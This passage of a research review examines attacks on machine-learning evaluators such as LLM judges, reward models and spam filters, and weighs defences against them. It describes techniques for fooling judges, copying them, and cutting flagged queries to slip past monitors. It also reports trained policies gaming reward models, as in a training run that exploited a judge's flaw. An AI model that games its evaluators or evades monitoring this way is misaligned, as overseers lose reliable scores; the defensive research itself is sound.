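Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that training models to be robust to altered inputs may be a poor investment if attacks are rare. Such training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

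Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and each successful attack does r times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Leaving aside the training bill, the robust model is then worth having if it loses less accuracy than

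z = A · p · r / (1 − p + p · r).

In their example, A is 95%, p is 1% and r is 1, so the developer should accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points. If an attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points. If an attack does that much damage and only one input in a thousand is an attack, the acceptable loss is 0.94 points. The decision depends heavily on p, which developers seldom know.

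Raff and colleagues advise most companies to start with cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up. In their own judgement, black-box attempts to fool a model are "realistic" and white-box attacks are "impractical". They also thought that few people would steal a model when they could build their own, which looks less convincing after Anthropic's accusations about mass copying of Claude.

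They support their argument with eight cases that other people had described as real or practical attacks. One was a crime, in which fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax system's face check and obtained $77 million. Two involved evaluators:

- Researchers evaded a spam filter from the company Proofpoint by collecting the details it added to emails, training a copy of the filter and building their attack on the copy.
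- Researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding text that the product associated with harmless programs.

Raff and colleagues think robust training was one of the few workable fixes for Cylance, because anyone could buy the product and take it apart. They consider the Proofpoint attack low-risk because the company had other checks in place. It is still a real example of an attack built on a copied evaluator, and the research on copying LLM judges has no such example.

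The eight cases can't show how common gaming is. Raff and colleagues left out incidents in which people worked without any automated method, such as the users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That exclusion makes sense in a paper about robust training, but a count of gaming would also need to include people who game an evaluator by guesswork.

### Attacks that leave no record

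These collections include an attack only if somebody notices it and reports it publicly. If defenders notice one attack in ten and publish one in ten of those, the collections will contain one attack in a hundred. Neither rate is known, and both probably vary with the method. For example, an essay that has fooled a judge is harder to notice than a blurred logo because it looks like any other essay with a good mark.

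Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. If the people running these systems can't say whether they would notice an attack, a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, says that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this and does not report a new search, so it doesn't strengthen the claim.

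A random audit can provide better evidence of how common attacks are. If an operator carefully checks 1,000 random inputs and finds no attacks, the true share is probably below 0.3%, provided the checkers would recognise one. An operator using an LLM judge doesn't need to know how an attack works. They can have people re-mark a random sample of answers and see how many high scores were undeserved, though some of those will be ordinary errors by the judge.

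Even a perfect count would show only what people had tried under the conditions of the time, not what would happen if someone with a stronger motive made a serious attempt. The Gmail researchers succeeded with gradients whether or not any criminal had tried it before them. Nasr and colleagues add that an attacker could run much the same search with random changes in place of gradients. The absence of gradient attacks should therefore give an evaluator's operator little reassurance, since most attacks that work through queries don't need the target's gradients.

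### Cheaper labour

If attackers choose the cheapest method, they may switch methods when costs change. In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, not calculating the adversarial input. Language models can now do some of that engineering work. In the 2026 experiments with BITE, for example, a small model made all the edits to the answers.

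Suppose an attack takes a specialist 12 days at $400 a day, or $4,800 in labour. Nobody would attempt it for a gain of $500, but if an AI agent could do the same work for $50, many more people would have a reason to try. Simple tricks would become cheaper too, so attackers might keep using them and produce more of them. Defenders can use the same models to inspect inputs and write new rules.

Experiments like BITE show that language models can do part of an attacker's work, but not that real attackers now rely on them. Researchers have rarely recorded what attacks cost, so it is also hard to say how much the cost has fallen. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers and found that only three put a price on an attack and none counted human effort.

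Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as companies improve the rest of their security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Cheap AI labour could make that shift happen sooner.

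## Experiments on defences

An evaluator's operator can give attackers less information, watch for suspicious queries, or make the evaluator harder to fool. Each defence helps against only some attackers.

| Defence | A person who submits once | An API customer | A policy in training | A holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less information | No effect | Needs more queries | Little effect, because training needs the rewards | No effect |
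| Watching queries | No effect | Risks a ban | No effect, because the developer wants the queries | No effect while practising |
| A harder evaluator | Helps | Helps | Helps if it removes flaws the policy can reach | Helps, but a long search often still succeeds |

### Returning less information

An API customer improves an input by watching how the score changes. To make this harder, the operator can hide probabilities and written reasons, round the scores, or return only pass or fail. Restricting the output in this way once looked like a strong defence for image classifiers. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, hiding everything except the label raised the median number of queries per attack from 11,550 to 2.7 million.

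Later attacks removed most of that protection. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the RayS attack needed a median of 328 queries on an ImageNet network, using labels alone and changing each pixel by about 3% of its range. Part of the drop comes from an easier goal, since any wrong label counts as success for RayS, but a spammer also needs only a wrong label.

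Limiting an LLM judge's feedback to which of two answers is better doesn't stop attacks. Under this limit, Yang and colleagues used BITE to turn the verdict in the attacker's favour on 69.5% of AlpacaEval's factual questions, compared with 32.7% for a single rewrite for clarity.

Hiding the evaluator's written reasons may be a more useful defence. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests on chat models, attacks took far fewer queries when the attacker could see the model's reasoning. But hiding the reasons also makes the service less helpful to honest users, who want to know what was wrong with their work. The Ladder avoids part of this problem on leaderboards by publishing only new records, but a judging service has to answer every customer.

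A developer can't withhold rewards from a policy it is training, and making them coarser may not prevent gaming. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a failed training run in which the policy found the judge's flaw from rewards that were only 0 or 1.

### Several judges, or several verdicts

An operator could also pick a judge at random for each submission. If an exploit adds two points with one of five judges and nothing with the others, its average gain falls to 0.4 points. If all five share the bias it relies on, the gain stays at two points.

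BITE's answers transferred poorly between judges, which suggests that choosing a judge at random would help against edits tuned to one judge. It would probably help less against the trained preambles, which kept half to three-quarters of their gain on new judges, or against padding, since all five of Yang and colleagues' judges tended to favour longer answers. Neither experiment tested random choice directly. Honest users' marks would also depend on which judge was chosen. Averaging the marks of all five judges avoids this but costs five times as much.

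Training a policy on the score of one randomly chosen judge per answer is almost the same as training it on the average score of all five judges. The training update is linear in the reward, so its expected value is the same in both cases, and random choice only adds noise.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably protect against empty answers and can make the problem worse. Majority voting favours whichever verdict the judge gives more often, so it reduces occasional mistakes but reinforces frequent ones. For example, if a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 84% of the time, whereas a 30% acceptance rate falls to 16%.

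### Why blocking gradients gave false security

Some defences are meant to make gradients useless without changing the output. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel in a picture to one of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the picture. But the classifier still makes the same mistakes. An attacker can find them by making larger changes and watching the output or, with access to the weights, by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding step.

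In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. All nine were meant to withstand attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on disrupting gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. To break defences that changed the input at random, for example, they averaged the gradient over many random changes.

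They also listed warning signs, including a black-box attack that does better than a gradient attack. This should not happen if the gradients are useful, since an attacker with the weights can run the black-box attack too. One example is Square Attack, which beat a gradient attack on handwritten digits.

Gradient masking is particularly pointless for most evaluators, because API customers never had the evaluator's gradients and a policy's training update doesn't use them. Gmail's repaired classifier uses a different kind of defence, scrambling the input with a key so that an attacker without the key can't work out what the model receives.

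### Counting the queries that get blocked

Researchers usually count all of an attacker's queries equally. With a spam filter or guard model, this misses something important. A message that passes attracts no attention, but a blocked one may lead to slower service, a human check or a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the measure

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier blocks, c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a blocked one. They applied it to existing label-only attacks on an ImageNet network, treating the picture's original label as the one that gets flagged. In the table, attacks in the first group limit the largest change to any pixel, and those in the second limit the total distance from the original picture.

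| Attack | Limit | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| HopSkipJump | Total distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Boundary Attack | Total distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |

If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each blocked query costs $2 in replacement accounts, RayS costs 33 cents in queries and $488 in accounts.

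Attackers can reduce the number of blocked queries by searching differently. Many label-only attacks repeatedly take a picture the filter allows and measure how far they can move it towards the forbidden one before the filter blocks it. With 1,000 possible positions, a binary search finds the limit in ten queries, and the filter blocks about five of them. An attacker who starts at the allowed picture and moves one position at a time needs up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is blocked. A compromise is to move 32 positions at a time until the first block, then return to the last allowed position and move one at a time. That takes at most about 63 queries, with two blocks.

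Using this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while its harmless queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. They then evaded a commercial detector of inappropriate images with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than ordinary RayS. The trade-off was much worse for attacks that limit total distance, where their stealthiest version cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and multiplied harmless ones by 350 to 1,400. That version would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were about a thousand times as damaging to the attacker as a harmless one.

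*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a method that attackers can tune to any ratio between the two costs, and reports that it beats these stealthy attacks. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred blocked queries are enough to alert a defender. An operator who bans accounts after ten blocked messages and makes new accounts hard to get could stop most attacks of this kind.

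This works for classifiers because a blocked message is evidence of abuse, whereas a judge's score of 4 out of 9 is evidence only that the essay is weak. None of BITE's 25 queries would be flagged, so the operator of a judge has to look for patterns across queries.

### Detecting copying in API traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for attempts to copy a language model by comparing batches of queries. A small language model first turns every query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares a batch of new queries with a batch of old ones that the operator trusts:

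difference = (average similarity among old queries) + (average similarity among new queries) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If both batches come from the same mix of users, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, the result is 0.20. The operator sets the alarm level by comparing trusted batches with one another, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

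The researchers tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack queries and normal queries, in batches of 1,500, and adapted several older detectors to the same task. PRADA analyses the distances between queries, SEAT searches for pairs of similar queries, and the Mahalanobis method measures how unusual each query is. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm for different shares of attacker queries in a batch.

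| Detector | No attacker (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A service that handles 1.5 million queries a day would check 1,000 such batches. The new detector would raise about three false alarms a day and the Mahalanobis method about 142, which may be more than the staff can investigate. The original version of PRADA, designed for image queries, did even worse, raising an alarm on 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers.

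The mixed batches simulate an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts or hides them among normal ones. Detection then depends on the attacker's share of the queries in each batch the operator examines. Examining individual accounts in small batches doesn't solve this, because the results are noisy. In a test on five of the combinations, where 10% of the queries came from attackers, the detector caught 93.6% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 4.8% of batches of 100.

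JudgeStealer's 600 queries would make up 40% of one batch if they arrived together. They would make up only 1%, well below the smallest share tested, if they were spread evenly over a day in which the service handled 60,000 queries. BITE's 25 queries are only 1.7% of one batch, but they are all versions of the same answer, so a check for near-duplicates might find them if they came from one account.

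An attacker who knows about the detector can also choose queries that look more normal. In one test, this cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% and above, the detector still caught every batch.

The detector's reliance on trusted traffic is a more serious weakness. When 5% of that traffic secretly came from attackers, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. At 10%, it rose to 93.9%, and the detector missed every batch in which 10% of queries came from attackers, because it was treating that mixture as normal. An operator under constant attack may therefore have trouble setting up the detector. The 0.3% figure is also probably optimistic, because the trusted and new normal queries in each test came from the same source, whereas real customers' questions change over time.

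### Honeypots and linked accounts

A honeypot is a decoy that wastes an attacker's effort. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) designed one for attackers who copy a model's knowledge of a specialist subject, such as medicine, by asking about names that appear in its earlier answers. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 obscure facts that were true but useless for the task, such as obsolete medical theories. When a session looks suspicious, the system mentions one of these facts in its answer. The attacker's program queries it, gets an answer that mentions three more, and then queries those.

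With 500 queries, the honeypot reduced agreement between the copy and the original from 44.0% to 37.8%, averaged over five benchmarks. It flagged none of 8,242 ordinary questions, but its performance was sensitive to small changes in the alarm threshold. On the medical test, a slightly lower threshold flagged 1.3% of ordinary questions. A slightly higher one delayed detection of the attacker from five queries to 115, and the honeypot then had no benefit.

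Splitting the same 500 queries over several sessions weakened the defence steadily:

| Sessions | Reduction in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.1 |

The last figure is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The method is also of little use to the operator of a judge. A judge that returns only a number cannot include the bait in its output, and JudgeStealer picks its questions from a pool prepared in advance.

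*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make extra accounts less useful without detecting anyone. A language model makes random choices as it writes, and a program generates these from a starting number called a seed. The method sets the seed according to the meaning of the question and how many similar questions the account has already asked. Someone with one account sees the usual variety, but two accounts that each ask the same question for the first time get the same random choices, and so the same answer.

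In the simplest version of the theory, 100 accounts collect no more distinct answers than one does, so the bound on the copy's error is ten times as large as it would be without the method. Copies also did worse in experiments on pictures, mathematics and code. Applied to an LLM judge, the method could stop attackers from using many accounts to average out random variation or to get a high score by chance. It wouldn't hide the judge's consistent preferences, and it wouldn't help a classifier that always gives the same input the same label, because there are no random choices to link.

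### Training the evaluator on attacks

Adversarial training means showing a model examples of attacks during training and penalising it for falling for them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied it to reward models and to two kinds of search model, which score how well a passage matches a query. For several of their methods, the penalty is

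w · max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²,

where r is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. If an altered answer scores 3.5 and the original 3.0, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered answer scores lower, there is no penalty.

They then attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it outscores a good one. Crude edits add, delete or swap letters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's weights to choose replacements. Plausible swaps use words suggested by a separate language model and need only the reward model's scores. A fourth attack inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates after medium-strength training.

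| Training used | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training also includes small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of each word. It worked well against inserted sentences and moderately well against the first two attacks. It hardly changed the success rate of plausible swaps, but it raised the average number of steps they took from 49 to 83. Each step scores 256 candidates, so the average rose from about 12,000 scores to 21,000. Few API customers could afford either number of scores, but a training run produces that many in an afternoon.

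The 97% figure probably overstates how often this attack counts as gaming, because swapping dozens of words can change what an answer says. In one published example, a harmful answer gained a statement that such content was illegal, which is some reason for a reward model to score it higher.

The results of these tests depend heavily on the size of the attack. In an experiment on a search model, adversarial training appeared to cut the success rate of crude edits from 72% to 9% when the attacker could try about 8,000 candidates. With 16 times as many candidates, the rate was almost 100% without the training and 78% with it. A company that tests a hardened evaluator with a small search will overestimate its robustness to a large one.

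More capable reward models were not reliably more robust. Tamber and colleagues tested three Skywork models trained on 26 million comparisons. Crude edits fooled the smallest model 86% of the time, the middle one 57% and the largest 84%.

### Whether a hardened reward model produces better policies

These attacks are useful to a developer only if they predict what a policy will do. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training policies based on Llama 3.1 8B against three reward models: an ordinary one and two with combined adversarial training, one at medium strength and one at high strength. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. The team repeated the experiment with a weaker and a stronger KL penalty.

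| Comparison | Weaker penalty: wins and losses | Stronger penalty: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Medium against ordinary | 46.3% to 42.6% | 46.1% to 39.9% |
| High against ordinary | 46.5% to 42.5% | 45.8% to 38.9% |
| Medium against high | 45.6% to 43.4% | 42.1% to 43.2% |

Both hardened reward models produced slightly better policies than the ordinary one, and the improvement was statistically significant. The policies also drifted less from the starting model, which is consistent with less gaming. Whether the medium-strength or high-strength model did better depended on the penalty, and neither difference was significant.

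Some adversarial training helped and adding more did not help further, but stronger training usually made the reward model harder to attack. For example, when Tamber and colleagues trained at high strength on gradient-guided swaps alone, that attack's success rate fell from 68% to 42%.

Robustness to white-box attacks therefore looks like a weak guide to how a policy will behave. It doesn't predict robustness to other attacks very well either, since plausible swaps still fooled the same high-strength model 90% of the time. Policies also exploit different flaws. They tend to write longer answers or leave out caveats, and none of the training examples targeted those habits. The experiment can't settle the question, because it used only three reward models and no human ratings. If Gemini shares a bias with the reward models, its verdicts won't reveal that bias.

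Ordinary accuracy changed little. On two public benchmarks, the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter reward model fell from 63.3% to 62.9% at both medium and high strength. The average for the 8-billion-parameter model used for the policies rose from 66.9% to 67.8% at medium strength and 67.1% at high. This is a much better trade-off than adversarial training gave Gmail's file classifier. The medium setting gave the same benefit as the high one with slightly better accuracy, which is one reason to prefer it.

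### Repairing known flaws

Developers can also target a flaw they have already found. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tried to stop judges from accepting empty answers. It took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples, had a language model answer each one, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which seldom contained any real work. It labelled these sentences as wrong answers and trained two judges, called Master reward models, on the old and new examples together.

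The judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, although none of the ten appeared in the new examples. The larger model still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller model's verdicts agreed closely with those of human markers (0.90 on Cohen's kappa), and its agreement with GPT-4o tied for the highest of the judges tested (0.91), so the fix does not seem to have made it worse at ordinary marking. The fix covers a narrow type of flaw, and the researchers suggest testing other signs of reasoning, such as phrases that imply the writer has checked the answer.

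HARVE, which Liu and colleagues published along with RewardHackBench, repairs a reward model without any training. A reward model's last layer multiplies its internal state h by a list of weights w to get the score. HARVE takes pairs in which the model wrongly preferred the flawed answer, and averages the difference between the two internal states. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents the flaw. For a single flaw, the new weights are

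w_new = w − α · (w · v) · v.

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for sound reasoning and one for unearned confidence, and w is (2, 1). With α = 1, the new weights are (2, 0), and unearned confidence no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, the new weights are (2, −0.25), and unearned confidence lowers the score.

The researchers chose α separately for each of eight reward models. Every value was above 1, and the highest was 2.5, so the edited models penalise the flaws instead of ignoring them. That helps on pairs where one answer has the flaw, but a policy trained on the edited scores might learn the opposite fault, such as adding pointless caveats.

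On the types of flaw HARVE targeted, the eight models preferred the good answer 62% of the time before the edit and 86% after it, though the paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Ordinary retraining on the same examples reached about 70%. On the flaws HARVE did not target, five models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. Some losses on a separate benchmark were larger. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36% to 29%, and another's on code fell from 44% to 37%, although both models' average scores on the benchmark rose. These results all come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show which flaws a policy would exploit after the edit.

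### Style control against BITE

Style control corrects scores after the evaluator has assigned them. The operator fits a regression that predicts the score from surface features, such as length, headings and bold text, and subtracts the part due to those features. If the regression attributes 0.002 points to each extra token, an answer lengthened by 100 tokens loses 0.2 points.

Yang and colleagues applied this correction to the answers from BITE and from the simpler attacks, and the scores hardly changed. A non-linear version did no better. They conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than these features capture, which is plausible because counting headings can't detect an invented claim that an answer is popular.

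But style control would also leave the scores largely unchanged if much of the gain came from clearer writing, which a correction for surface features isn't meant to remove. The same would be true if much of the gain came from chance, through keeping the highest of 25 scores.
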